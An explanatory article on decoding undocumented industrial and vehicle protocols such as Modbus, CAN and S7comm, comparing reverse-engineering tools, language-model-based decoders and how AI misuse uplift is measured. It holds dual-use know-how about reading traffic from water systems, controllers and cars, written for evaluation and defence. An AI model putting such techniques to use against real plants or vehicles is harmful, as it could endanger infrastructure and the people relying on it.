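# Language models, undocumented industrial protocols and the measurement of uplift

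## What is an undocumented industrial protocol?

An industrial protocol is a set of rules for the messages that machines exchange, such as a temperature reading from a sensor or a controller's command to close a valve. A protocol is undocumented when its makers have published no description of those messages, so an outsider who records them sees only numbers. Engineers and security researchers have long worked out such protocols by hand or with specialised software. A newer worry is that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write code and analyse technical data, and so might do this work for someone who means harm and knows nothing about industry.

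### The machines and their networks

Engineers call the equipment in question operational technology (OT), meaning computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The usual reference is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, which counts factory controls, building ventilation and transport systems as OT alongside power grids and waterworks. (NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.)

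In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the depth and sends the number to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers and motors. The PLC compares the depth with a set point, the value the operators want, and starts or stops a pump accordingly. The pump changes the depth, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. NIST calls this a control loop and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Operators watch the depth on a screen and can change the set point from there.

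In the simplest wiring, a separate cable runs from the controller to each sensor. A fieldbus replaces these cables with a shared network that links controllers to sensors and actuators (the pumps, valves and motors that act on the process). Because many devices share one line, each message has to identify the device it concerns.

Fieldbuses are becoming less common in new factory equipment. *Industrial network market shares report 2026* (Jansson, 2026), an annual count by the equipment maker HMS Networks, reports that fieldbuses account for 14% of newly installed network nodes, while Industrial Ethernet, a family of protocols that run over ordinary network cabling, accounts for 79%. The Ethernet share was 34% in 2015. These figures cover only new equipment, and OT stays in service for a long time, so installed networks are older than the figures suggest.

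### Modbus, a protocol with a public format

Modbus dates from 1979 and is still in use. Jansson puts its two main versions at 5% and 3% of new nodes. The Modbus Organization publishes the protocol's rules on its *Specifications and Implementation Guides* page, where anyone can read them. According to its *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b3* (2012), one machine sends a request and another replies. The request starts with a one-byte function code, which specifies whether to read or write and what type of data. The rest of the request gives the details needed for that action, such as where to start reading and how many items to return. Most measurements are stored in registers, which are numbered 16-bit slots that each hold a whole number from 0 to 65,535.

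With the specification in hand, a reader can take any standard Modbus message apart. Suppose the message comes from the waterworks and the reply contains the number 2,150. The specification explains that this is the content of a register. It does not explain that the register belongs to the tank, that the sensor counts in millimetres, or that the sensor sits 20 centimetres above the tank floor. Somebody who knows all this can compute the depth:

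0.2 + 0.001 × 2,150 = 2.35 metres.

The designers of Modbus left those facts out on purpose, because they wanted a format that would fit any device. The same register can therefore hold a tank level in one plant and a motor temperature in the next. The specification describes the link between the registers and what the device does as "totally vendor device specific". The same sentence appears in the 2006 version by Modbus-IDA and in oneM2M's *A.4 Data model*, part of a standard for connecting machines.

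### CAN, a public envelope with private contents

The Controller Area Network (CAN) is the message bus that links the control units of most vehicles, the small computers that run the engine, brakes, dashboard and other systems. Its message formats and priority rule are public. A classic CAN message carries an identifier, a length and a payload of at most 8 bytes. The identifier also sets the message's priority when two control units try to transmit at once. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) describes a newer variant, CAN FD, which allows 64 bytes.

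Manufacturers pack several signals into the payload of a CAN message, often side by side and without any label. To display the fuel level, for example, a car's dashboard has to read the right bits out of 64. A DBC file is the manufacturer's list of what each group of bits means. *CANcept* (2026), which presents a tool for generating test traffic, gives a typical entry. It defines a message called EngineStatus, names the engine's control unit as the sender, and places two signals, engine speed and temperature, in an 8-byte payload.

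For every signal the file lists a starting bit, a length, a scale and an offset. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) writes the conversion as

V_signal = o + s × V_raw,

where V_raw is the number in the payload, s the scale and o the offset. It is the same sum that turned 2,150 into 2.35 metres. The paper applies it to recorded traffic from a Kia Soul, and the recording gives a good idea of what an outsider faces without the file. One part of it, free of attacks, has 3,713,146 rows and four columns: identifier, length, data and timestamp. No column holds a meaning. An 8-byte payload contains 2,080 different unbroken runs of bits, and any of them could in principle be the fuel level.

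*CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) notes that manufacturers usually keep DBC files confidential. However, researchers have published decoded message formats for many vehicle models, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of CAN security. Manufacturers build many cars to the same design, so a format worked out on one car should largely hold for others of that model, whereas a register list from one waterworks may be useless at another.

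### Closed protocols

Some manufacturers publish nothing about their protocols. *Reverse engineering of industrial control protocol* (Wu, Zhang, Hetu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls a protocol closed when no public documentation covers its message formats, the meaning of its fields or its operating logic. Such a protocol may include undocumented commands, fields whose position changes between messages, or encryption. It may also require messages in a particular order, which cannot be learned from any single message. Even without these obstacles, industrial traffic is hard to interpret because it is binary and seldom contains text, whereas an unencrypted request for a web page is mostly readable text.

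It is not entirely clear how common closed protocols are. Wu and colleagues describe industrial protocols as largely proprietary. But the three leading protocols in Jansson's count, the Ethernet protocols PROFINET, EtherNet/IP and EtherCAT, make up 75% of new nodes, and industry bodies maintain specifications for all three. Both descriptions can be true because a vendor can add private messages on top of a standard format, and Wu and colleagues mention cases of this. Knowing that a network uses a standard protocol is therefore weak evidence that an outsider could read its traffic.

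### Four kinds of missing knowledge

"Undocumented" covers at least four different gaps, and a person or a program can close one of them while the others stay open.

Message layout is where each field of a message begins and ends. Suppose three neighbouring bytes in a message from the water tank hold the values 8, 102 and 90, and the level occupies the first two. Together, those two give 8 × 256 + 102 = 2,150, the correct level. A reader who starts one byte too late gets 102 × 256 + 90 = 26,202, which would mean the water was more than 26 metres deep. The reader also needs to know the byte order. Modbus transmits the more significant byte of a register first, but Wu and colleagues warn that devices which nominally share a protocol can still differ in byte order, padding and register numbering.

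Field meaning is what a field is for. Even when its boundaries are known, a two-byte field could hold a measurement, a command, a counter, the length of the message or a checksum (a number computed from the rest of the message so that the receiver can detect errors). Someone who mistakes a counter for a tank's level will see the tank appear to fill steadily, then empty instantly when the counter resets to zero.

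The point map is the record of which register or signal corresponds to which sensor or device at a given site. It shows, for example, that a reading of 2,150 is the depth of the north tank in millimetres above the sensor. For a Modbus system, the map is what the public specification leaves out. It may be in a spreadsheet, the PLC's program or the labels on the operators' screens. At a badly kept site, parts of it may exist only in an engineer's memory.

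Process knowledge is an understanding of how the physical plant behaves and what would damage it. NIST separates the process, which produces the system's output, from the controller, which keeps that output within specification. All the messages belong to the controller's side. Someone who perfectly decodes a reading of 2.35 metres still cannot tell from it whether that is high or low for this tank, how quickly the depth can change, what else depends on the water, or what happens if the reading is wrong. Many hazardous processes also have a separate safety system that brings the plant to a safe state when a threshold is crossed. NIST notes that such systems are often independent of the ordinary controls, so traffic from the control network may show no trace of them.

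The three cases then look like this:

| | Modbus | CAN in a production car | Closed fieldbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message layout | Public | Outer frame public, signal boundaries in the DBC file | May be hidden |
| Field meaning | Public | In the DBC file | May be hidden |
| Point map | Held by the site | Largely in the DBC file, shared across a model | Held by the site |
| Process knowledge | Held by engineers and operators | Held by the manufacturer's engineers | Held by engineers and operators |

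Nobody can recover everything in the table from message bytes alone. Layout leaves statistical traces in the traffic, and meaning does too, to a degree. An analyst may be able to guess the point map where two signals move together, as a pump's status and a tank's level do. But two identical tanks can produce identical traffic, and then analysis can't show which is the north tank. Process knowledge is even harder to recover from traffic because it is found in drawings, manuals and experience.

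### Why people decode protocols

Protocol reverse engineering means inferring a protocol's message format, meaning or behaviour without its specification. Most of the published work on it has defensive or practical aims.

Intrusion detection is the most common motive in the research on vehicles. CAN has no built-in security, so researchers build systems that monitor the bus for suspicious traffic. Some of these need no decoding. Koltai and colleagues distinguish detectors that use only the timing and order of messages from detectors that inspect the payload. Timing-based detectors are lightweight and catch crude floods of messages, but an intruder who imitates normal timing can evade them. Detecting that a fuel level has jumped from full to empty within a second is easier if researchers know which bits hold the fuel level.

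The everyday reason to work out an undocumented protocol is to make equipment from different companies work together. Wu and colleagues describe an operator's screen from one company that has to exchange data with a PLC from another, where the PLC uses a private extension of a standard protocol. Without the full specification, the screen may misread the replies, and it can show a plausible but wrong tank level with no sign of an error. The same problem arises in repairs, because plants keep equipment running for decades and documentation goes missing. Whoever connects a replacement part must then find out what the old one was transmitting.

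Testing for flaws is the use closest to an attacker's. A researcher who understands a closed protocol can check whether it accepts commands from anyone or sends sensitive data unencrypted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge also helps attackers, who can exploit the blind spots that hamper defenders. They warn against experiments on live equipment, where a trial message the sender does not understand can change a set point or halt production, and recommend simulations instead. Existing methods vary greatly in how accurately they decode traffic.

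### What uplift means

If a language model helps with any of this, the help is of interest to a safety evaluator only in so far as it changes what people can do. The usual word is uplift: the increase in a person's or group's chance of success that is due to access to a model. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

Suppose 100 programmers try to find the tank level in a recording, 50 with a model and 50 without. The group without the model is the control arm of the study. If 30 programmers succeed with the model and 20 succeed without it, the success rates are 60% and 40%, and the uplift is 20 percentage points.

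Organisations use the term less consistently than this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that RAND, a US research institute, has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Security Institute has tied it to misuse by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for differences between successive model versions. Only the first two senses compare people with and without a model.

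How large an uplift appears also depends on the scale used to report it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose by about 12 percentage points and more than tripled. The paper's headline figure for the same result, 4.16, is an odds ratio, which is higher than the ratio of the two accuracy rates.

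A model's test score measures how often the model succeeds when working alone. It doesn't measure uplift, because it contains no information about how well people do without the model. If a model finds the tank level in 90 recordings out of 100, but a programmer with free software already finds it in 88, the model can add little. People may also fail to get the model to perform as well as it did in the test, or fail to notice when its answer is wrong.

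The clearest measured example comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and leading models chosen for their high scores on biology tests. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the group with models had completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without. The difference of 1.4 percentage points is well within chance, but no one could have predicted this result from the models' test scores. Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit, and the group with models did tend to get further through the individual steps.

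In a similar case from cybersecurity, 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 for RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, about half of them with AI tools. A later RAND report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), describes the uplift as statistically insignificant. It also tested AI agents, models that carry out a task through software tools with little human direction, and concluded that the systems of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had. When a novice can hand over the whole task, the agent's own score becomes a better guide to the success rate with the model. Measuring uplift still requires an estimate of the success rate without the model, and the choice of comparison can change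 the result.

For industrial systems, there is also a gap between the task in a test and the harm it is meant to represent. Finding the tank level in a recording is a different task from disrupting a waterworks. The attacker of most concern here can code but lacks industrial knowledge, which raises two separate questions. Which of the layout, meaning, point map and process can language models decode? And is decoding what this attacker lacks, or does the difficulty lie elsewhere?

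## How well do methods without language models decode industrial and vehicle traffic?

Researchers were automating protocol reverse engineering long before language models could write code. Some of their tools are free to download, so a programmer in the control arm of an uplift study could use them. Most of the tools are either traffic-based, which means they look for statistical patterns across captured messages, or program-based, which means they record how software that implements the protocol handles each byte.

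### Traffic-based methods

A traffic-based tool usually needs only a recording. If somebody records 10,000 messages at the waterworks in an unknown format, the tool first sorts them into groups that appear to be one type of message, such as read requests or write requests, because the same position can hold a level in one type and a command in another. It then lines up the messages in each group and compares them position by position. A byte that never changes is probably a fixed marker, and one that goes up by one each time is probably a counter. The tool places a boundary where the statistics change abruptly between neighbouring bytes. It outputs a proposed message layout, sometimes with a guess at the role of each field.

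The tool can wrongly split a single value, such as the tank level, into two fields. A level of 2,150 is stored as two bytes, 8 and 102. When the water rises or falls by a few centimetres, the second byte changes, but the first remains 8 for any level from 2,048 to 2,303. If the level stays in that range throughout the recording, as it might on a quiet afternoon, the tool is likely to mistake the first byte for a fixed marker that is separate from the level.

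Wu and colleagues trace the lining-up step to Protocol Informatics, a project that borrowed its algorithm from bioinformatics. Discoverer, an early and influential tool, relies partly on stretches of text and fails on purely binary messages, a serious weakness in industrial traffic. Two messages of the same type can contain very different data, so similar bytes are a poor guide to type. NetPlier instead calculates which field the receiving device most probably uses to recognise the type. IPART, designed for industrial protocols, places each boundary by a vote among several simple rules, so that one misleading statistic does less damage.

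All of these tools can learn only from messages sent during the recording. If nobody pressed the emergency stop, the recording contains no emergency-stop message. Encryption is a harder obstacle, since well-encrypted bytes look random. Computing time can also be a problem, because some tools compare every message with every other, and 10,000 messages make about 50 million pairs.

DynPRE sends slightly altered messages to a device and learns from the replies, so it isn't limited to what a recording contains. It needs a device that will answer, and using it on live equipment carries the risks that Wu and colleagues warn about.

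### Program-based methods

A program-based tool needs a copy of software that reads the protocol, a way to run it, and usually at least one message to feed it. The standard technique is dynamic taint analysis, in which the tool tags each byte of the incoming message and follows the tags as the program copies, combines and compares the bytes. If the program joins two bytes into one number, they probably form one field. If it then uses that number to decide how many more bytes to read, the field is a length.

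This method can show from one message that the 8 and the 102 belong together, because a program that displays the tank level has to combine them whether or not the 8 ever changes. Statistics might not show this even from thousands of messages.

Polyglot, an early tool of this kind, returns a flat list of fields. AutoFormat also recovers fields inside other fields, and Tupni detects repeated structures. Wu and colleagues describe ICSPRF, which applies a finer-grained version of the analysis to binary industrial protocols. They also describe Spenny, which explores the possible paths through a program and so depends much less on sample traffic.

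BinPRE is a recent and prominent tool of this kind. It compares the machine instructions that handle neighbouring bytes, merges bytes that the program treats alike, and applies hand-written rules to label the results. *SEMPRE* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a rival tool built on a language model, gives several examples of these rules failing. For instance, BinPRE does not accept a slash in a filename, although the file-transfer protocol permits one. In a message from S7comm, a protocol for Siemens controllers, it reads a two-byte length as two separate lengths.

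BinPRE also relies on the program reading each message only once. The software of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, reads its messages twice, and BinPRE's accuracy on it fell almost to zero. When Xu and colleagues gave the tool information about the second reading, its accuracy rose to a middling level, and it got every boundary right in 2 messages out of 10.

Access is often the larger problem. Many studies assume that the researcher already has a device's firmware, the software stored inside it. Wu and colleagues point out that physical security, separated networks and access rules usually prevent researchers from getting it at a working plant. Somebody who buys the same model of device may find it easier, but extracting the firmware can still require opening the case and getting past encryption.

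An analyst who has the program may still be unable to recover the point map, because a general-purpose Modbus driver reads registers without any record of what their values represent.

### How to score a decoder

Researchers usually report three numbers. Precision is the share of a tool's answers that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the tool found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two and runs from 0 to 1:

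F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An evaluation must also specify what counts as an answer, because the choice can reverse its conclusion. Xu and colleagues give the example of a seven-byte message, with bytes numbered 0 to 6. They describe a layout by listing the last byte of each field, after an initial −1 that marks the position just before the message. The true list, [−1, 1, 5, 6], gives three fields: bytes 0–1, bytes 2–5 and byte 6. A tool predicts [−1, 2, 3, 5, 6], which gives four: bytes 0–2, byte 3, bytes 4–5 and byte 6.

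One way to score this is to count matching offsets, meaning the numbers in the lists. The tool gave five offsets, and three (−1, 5 and 6) are in the true list of four. A stricter way is to count whole fields with both ends in the right place, and only byte 6 meets that standard.

| | Correct | Predicted | True | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By offset | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.67 |
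| By field | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.29 |

The tool looks fairly good when scored by offset but poor when scored by field. The offset score is too generous here because it counts −1 and 6, the beginning and end of the message, which are known without any analysis. A tool that treated the whole message as one field would list [−1, 6], so its precision would be 2/2, its recall 2/4, and its F1 score 0.67, the same as the first tool's. Its score by field would be zero.

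Field scoring can in turn be too harsh, since one misplaced boundary makes the fields on both sides of it count as wrong. An analyst who plans to correct the layout by hand might still find a single correct boundary useful. But the field score is the relevant one for reading a tank level without supervision, because an error at either end of the field gives the wrong number.

Xu and colleagues score by field and report that the BinPRE paper scores by offset, so figures from the two papers are not comparable, even for the same tool on the same protocol. The problem extends across this area of research. Wu and colleagues found that two papers on sorting industrial messages into types share no metric. One reports "conciseness" and "coverage", and the other reports "purity" and an F score. Of the work Wu and colleagues surveyed, only 14% relies entirely on public data, and 58% offers no easy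 way to get the data.

Mistakes can also go unnoticed. While comparing intrusion detectors for cars, Koltai and colleagues found that a widely cited paper appeared to have swapped two of its counts, which inflated its results. The paper's authors confirmed the inconsistency.

### Scores on industrial protocols

Xu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison available because they ran six earlier tools on the same protocols and scored them all by field. Four of the protocols are industrial: Modbus, EtherNet/IP, S7comm and DNP3, which is common in power and water systems. BinaryInferno, the one tool not yet described, is traffic-based and combines several statistical rules. The table gives F1 scores for finding fields.

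| Tool | Family | Modbus | DNP3 | EtherNet/IP | S7comm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinPRE | Program | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| AutoFormat | Program | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Tupni | Program | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Polyglot | Program | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| DynPRE | Traffic, with probing | 0.51 | no result | 0.19 | 0.64 (31 of 41 messages) |
| BinaryInferno | Traffic | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

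Results vary at least as much between protocols as between tools. Modbus messages are short and simple, and BinPRE found essentially all of their fields. EtherNet/IP and S7comm wrap one protocol inside another. In one EtherNet/IP message that Xu and colleagues analyze, the inner protocol takes up nearly half of the bytes. Older tools tend to stop at the wrapper or treat the whole message as one long list of fields, and both approaches produce wrong fields.

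Tools with low F1 scores can fail in different ways. On EtherNet/IP, BinPRE had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.15, so nearly everything it reported was right, but it missed most of the fields. Polyglot found 61% of the fields, but 36% of its answers were correct. BinPRE would suit someone who must not act on a wrong field, while Polyglot would suit someone who can check a long list of candidates.

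The table warrants some caution because Xu and colleagues were testing competitors to their own tool, on just 41 to 53 messages per protocol. They ran the original code for the four program-based tools but had to rewrite DynPRE and BinaryInferno from the published descriptions, so the traffic-based rows are the least reliable. Any such test also needs protocols whose correct layout is already known, as it is for these four, so the scores may not hold for a closed fieldbus that nobody outside the manufacturer has decoded.

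### What the labels leave out

Decoding a message also requires working out what each field means, and the labels that tools attach to fields are coarse. BinPRE chooses from six functions: command, length, delimiter, checksum, filename and "aligned". In tests by Xu and colleagues, it scored 1.00 for these labels on Modbus, but a tool can get a perfect score without identifying that a message is about water.

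Scoring rules also affect the results for labels. BinPRE often gave a DNP3 field several data types at once, such as integer and string. Xu and colleagues counted every such answer as wrong, even if one of the types was right, and BinPRE scored zero for types on DNP3.

Wu and colleagues consider shallow meaning one of the main weaknesses of the whole field. A DNP3 message can contain a measurement and a quality flag, which indicates, among other things, whether the device is online. A tool that labels both as "data" loses the distinction an operator would care about most. MSERA, a method for industrial protocols, correctly labelled more than 85% of fields in unpublished data from Modbus and another public protocol, but its labels are also general, such as "address" or "length".

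Some researchers have tried to improve decoding by adding evidence from outside the traffic. ARES compares the relationships among variables in a PLC's program with those among the plant's sensor records. If one variable always rises shortly after another switches on, and the tank level always rises shortly after the pump starts, the first variable probably represents the tank level and the second the pump. CASI tracks moving equipment in footage from the plant's cameras and looks for fields in the traffic that change at the same moment, such as a bit that flips whenever a valve closes.

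These methods attempt to recover the point map, and they need more than a recording to do it. CASI cannot detect a chemical concentration, and a badly placed camera or a clock that is a few seconds off can spoil the match. ARES needs the control program and the sensor records. An operator who has lost the documentation for an old system may well have all this material, but an outsider with only a recording does not.

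Analysing the control program itself comes closest to recovering process knowledge. ICSREF reconstructs the structure of compiled control programs and reports 100% accuracy on its own collection, which covers mainly one manufacturer's controllers. A reconstructed program might show that the pump stops at 2.35 metres, but it would not show whether the engineers chose that figure to protect the tank, the pump or something downstream.

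### CAN, where single bits carry meaning

The tools in the table work with whole bytes, which suits CAN poorly because a manufacturer can pack eight on/off signals into one byte. Suppose the lowest bit is 1 when the driver's door is open and the third-lowest is 1 when the boot is open. When both are open and the other six bits are 0, the byte has the value 5, and an analysis that treats 5 as a quantity can't identify the two signals. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool has this limitation.

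CAN is easier in other ways. Every message carries an identifier, so the tool does not have to infer which messages belong together. Messages also repeat many times a second. The biggest advantage is OBD-II, a standard diagnostic system that the United States has required in new cars since 1996. It reports some quantities, such as vehicle speed, in a published format. A researcher can request the car's speed through OBD-II and then look for a signal in the private traffic that changes in the same way.

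CAN researchers divide the task into tokenization (finding where each signal begins and ends) and translation (working out what it represents). These correspond to message layout and field meaning. The usual clue for tokenization is the bit-flip rate, the share of successive messages in which a given bit changes. In a four-bit counter that goes up by one with each message, the rates from the highest bit to the lowest are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. If the bit after the lowest one hardly ever flips, it probably belongs to a new signal.

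READ, an early tool, relied on this clue alone and tended to cut signals into too many pieces. CAN-D added more statistics about neighbouring bits. *ByCAN* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) started with whole bytes and then divided them into bits, because manufacturers often align signals with bytes, and 98% of the 34,495 signals in OpenDBC, a public collection of hand-decoded DBC files, are no longer than 16 bits.

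ByCAN is no longer current, but its results are unusually detailed. Lin and colleagues recorded traffic from a 2006 Mazda 3, a 2017 Honda Civic and a 2022 Toyota RAV4 Hybrid while operating as many of each car's functions as they could. Collecting the data took about two minutes on average. They scored the tools only on the signals that OpenDBC lists for these cars, so signals that nobody had decoded by hand did not count.

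ByCAN sorts signals under four general labels: "unused" for bits that never change, "switch" for states that change rarely, "dynamic" for quantities such as speed, and "verification" for counters and checksums. In the table, slicing accuracy is the share of signal bits that a tool placed correctly, and coverage is the share of signals that it placed inside the true boundaries.

| Tool | Slicing accuracy | Slicing coverage | Labelling accuracy | Labelling accuracy without unused bits |
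|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByCAN | 80% | 95% | 69% | 43% |
| CAN-D | 64% | 89% | 68% | 37% |
| READ | 52% | 84% | 64% | 23% |

The last column excludes unused bits, which are trivial to recognise, much like the beginning and end of a message in the scoring example. Without them, ByCAN gives the right general label to fewer than half of the signals. Its slicing accuracy is also lower for the lengths that typically hold measurements, at 46% for 8-bit signals and 59% for 16-bit ones.

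This is partly because many signals never changed during the recording. Among signals that the researchers had triggered, ByCAN correctly labelled 95% of switches and 71% of dynamic signals. So an analyst who can sit in the car and press every button has a large advantage over one who has only somebody else's recording.

ByCAN can also give dynamic signals specific names by comparing them with the diagnostic data. All the names it assigned for engine speed and throttle position were correct, as were half of those for vehicle speed. Lin and colleagues note that few dynamic signals reached this stage, so these rates are based on a handful of cases.

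### CAN decoding in 2026

More recent work has focused on finding a few useful signals quickly. In *A Real-Time Approach to Autonomous CAN Bus Reverse Engineering*, Setterstrom and Straub (2026) looked for the accelerator, brake and steering wheel signals. Their system compares CAN traffic with readings from a motion sensor fixed inside the vehicle and ranks the signals by how closely they follow the vehicle's acceleration, braking and turning.

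The system cuts every payload into 16-bit slices instead of tokenizing it, so many slices do not match real signals. In the engine message in *CANcept*, engine speed fills the first 16 bits, so the first slice captures it exactly. Temperature takes up only the next 8 bits, so the second slice mixes it with 8 other bits. Setterstrom and Straub argue that a rough slice is enough to find the right message, and their results mostly support this.

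The main test vehicle was a 2016 GMC Sierra pickup. After 15 bursts of acceleration, the leading candidate for the accelerator had a correlation of 0.83 with the vehicle's movement, and the runner-up had 0.66. After only three bursts, several candidates had been practically tied. Steering was noisier, with a final correlation of 0.61 for the leading candidate, but that candidate had ranked first since the sixth turn. For the brake, two candidates finished at 0.744 and 0.743, and correlation alone cannot show whether both reflect the pedal or one merely changes along with it.

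The term "real-time" needs some qualification because Setterstrom and Straub replayed drives recorded for earlier studies. Their procedure also requires a person to spend time inside the stationary vehicle, working the pedals and steering wheel for calibration and confirming the result on a display. The paper's main results are rankings, with no error rate across a large set of vehicles.

Some researchers still decode signals by hand. In *Reverse Engineering of CAN (Controller Area network) of an Electric vehicle*, Kumar, Sahu and colleagues (2026) matched signals to a driver's actions and then checked whether the signals still made sense while the car was charging. This is a good check because a signal that follows speed by coincidence is unlikely to behave sensibly in a parked car.

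Decoding techniques carry over from one vehicle to another, but the decoded formats mostly do not. Bolarinwa and Peters (2026), in *The Simple Complexity of Reverse Engineering a Vehicle CAN Bus*, conclude that the basic methods are consistent but must be adapted to each vehicle's implementation. Setterstrom and Straub mention companies that sell add-on self-driving kits and still have to do extensive manual decoding for each vehicle they support.

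A partial exception arises when manufacturers reuse message identifiers across models. A tool called CANMatch looks for a vehicle's identifiers in a library of decoded vehicles and copies over the signal boundaries and meanings of any that match, so its results are limited by what the library contains.

A method's accuracy may also vary between vehicles, though the evidence is thin. Lin and colleagues report averages over their three cars, in which ByCAN's slicing accuracy ranged from 48% for one message identifier to 96% for another. Koltai and colleagues found that the performance of five intrusion detectors varied considerably across seven datasets from different vehicles. Detecting an intrusion is a different task from decoding a signal, but the finding suggests that a good result on one car is weak evidence of how well a method will work on another.

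### Language models on CAN

No published study appears to have measured how accurately a language model recovers unknown CAN signals; the closest ones test other tasks. *CAN-QA* (Chen, Deevi and colleagues, 2026) turned CAN recordings into 33,128 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. The models did adequately on questions about surface statistics but struggled with those about timing or several conditions at once. Answering these questions doesn't require identifying what any signal means. *Foundation CAN LM* (2026) presents a model trained on CAN data for insurance tasks such as detecting collisions, but its input signals are already decoded.

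The one public case of actual decoding is a demonstration by a company that sells CAN equipment. Falch, in *AI CAN Bus Reverse Engineering [Claude Code]*, gave Anthropic's coding agent analysis scripts and asked it to find particular signals. The agent had a recording from a 2010 Mercedes E350 and diagnostic data for comparison, and it recovered vehicle speed and engine speed in under five minutes. Both closely matched the diagnostic values. In a Hyundai i10 it found several signals but no match for others, including engine load and air pressure. Falch suggests that some of these were absent from the traffic or changed too little to identify.

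For an Opel Astra, the agent worked from a phone video of the dashboard instead of diagnostic data. It found the right signal, but its speeds were about 7% too high because it copied the dashboard's error. Car dashboards overstate speed to comply with regulations.

Falch expects the approach to recover more than 90% of signals where a clean reference exists, and estimates that it saves over 95% of the time. These figures are one person's impressions from a few examples, and Falch already knew the right answers while developing the scripts with the model. Falch also says the work becomes hard without a physical quantity to compare against. ByCAN and the GMC tests also depend on such a comparison.

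The result is hard to interpret because the work was split between the model and scripts. The model wrote the scripts beforehand, chose which to run and checked whether the answers were plausible. The scripts calculated the flip rates, ranked the candidates and fitted the scale and offset. The model's part may be most of the job for a person who cannot program. Falch did not test the same scripts without a model, which would be the fair comparison for an attacker who can program.

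## What do language models add to protocol decoding?

BinPRE's hand-written rules fail when a protocol does something their designers did not expect. A language model could interpret how a program handles each byte instead, because its training text includes a lot about how protocols usually work. Few researchers have tested this idea on industrial protocols. The most detailed test is by Xu and colleagues, whose tool SEMPRE uses o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

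### How SEMPRE works

Like BinPRE, SEMPRE runs a program on a message and records a trace of how the program uses each byte. The trace also shows where the program repeated steps, as it would when reading a list. SEMPRE then gives o3 both the message and the trace.

The model starts with the message layout. It works through the message field by field, suggesting several places where each field could end. It scores these alternatives by how well they fit the trace, and SEMPRE keeps the best one. If part of the message appears to be a complete message in another protocol, the model analyses that part separately.

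The model then labels the fields and uses its most confident labels to revise the layout. Suppose a reply from the waterworks contains the byte 2, followed by the bytes 8 and 102, which encode the tank level. If the program uses the 2 to decide how much more to read, the 2 is probably a length, and the two bytes after it probably form one block of data. SEMPRE repeats these steps until the answer stops improving or it reaches a preset limit.

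SEMPRE treats each message separately, so it can start from just one. But it can't use patterns that appear only across messages, such as a counter that goes up by one with each message.

Another weakness is that o3 grades its own answers. If it is confident about a wrong label, SEMPRE may interpret the rest of the message to fit the mistake. Xu and colleagues list among their contributions a proof that the procedure reaches a local optimum, an answer that no small revision would improve. But in the body of the paper, they assume that the confident labels are reliable and state that their result does not guarantee a local optimum.

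### Scores for finding fields

Xu and colleagues tested SEMPRE on 360 messages from eight public protocols, four of them industrial. SEMPRE's average F1 score for finding fields was 0.76, compared with 0.39 for BinPRE. The two tools use the same kind of byte-by-byte evidence, so most of the difference should come from how they interpret it.

These averages pool all the messages, and EtherNet/IP alone supplies about 41% of the fields, so the industrial results are more informative when separated by protocol. The table also includes AutoFormat, the best of the six earlier tools if the four industrial protocols count equally, and o3 without SEMPRE.

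| Protocol | Messages | SEMPRE | o3 alone | BinPRE | AutoFormat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DNP3 | 53 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| EtherNet/IP | 50 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| S7comm | 41 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Simple average | | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The language model added nothing on Modbus, because BinPRE had already found essentially every field. SEMPRE did worse on DNP3 than AutoFormat, a much older tool. The program that reads DNP3 checks nearly every byte, which produces a very long trace. Xu and colleagues therefore had to leave out more than 90% of the analysis data to fit o3's input limit. A model that accepts longer inputs might do better.

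The large gains are on EtherNet/IP and S7comm, which wrap one protocol inside another. Even there, the size of the gain depends on the comparison. DynPRE scored 0.64 on the 31 S7comm messages it could handle. Using the best earlier tool for each industrial protocol would give an average of about 0.75, not far below SEMPRE's 0.85. But identifying the best tool requires the correct layout, which nobody has in advance for an undocumented protocol. SEMPRE's main advantage is therefore its consistency. It scored at least 0.80 on all four industrial protocols, while every earlier tool did badly on at least one.

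SEMPRE also makes fewer false suggestions. Across all eight protocols, it found 4,822 of 6,465 true fields, while the runner-up found 3,889. Polyglot and Tupni matched the runner-up's recall, but only 23% of the fields those two tools reported were correct, compared with 77% of SEMPRE's. For an analyst who checks every suggestion by hand, the difference would mostly mean less work.

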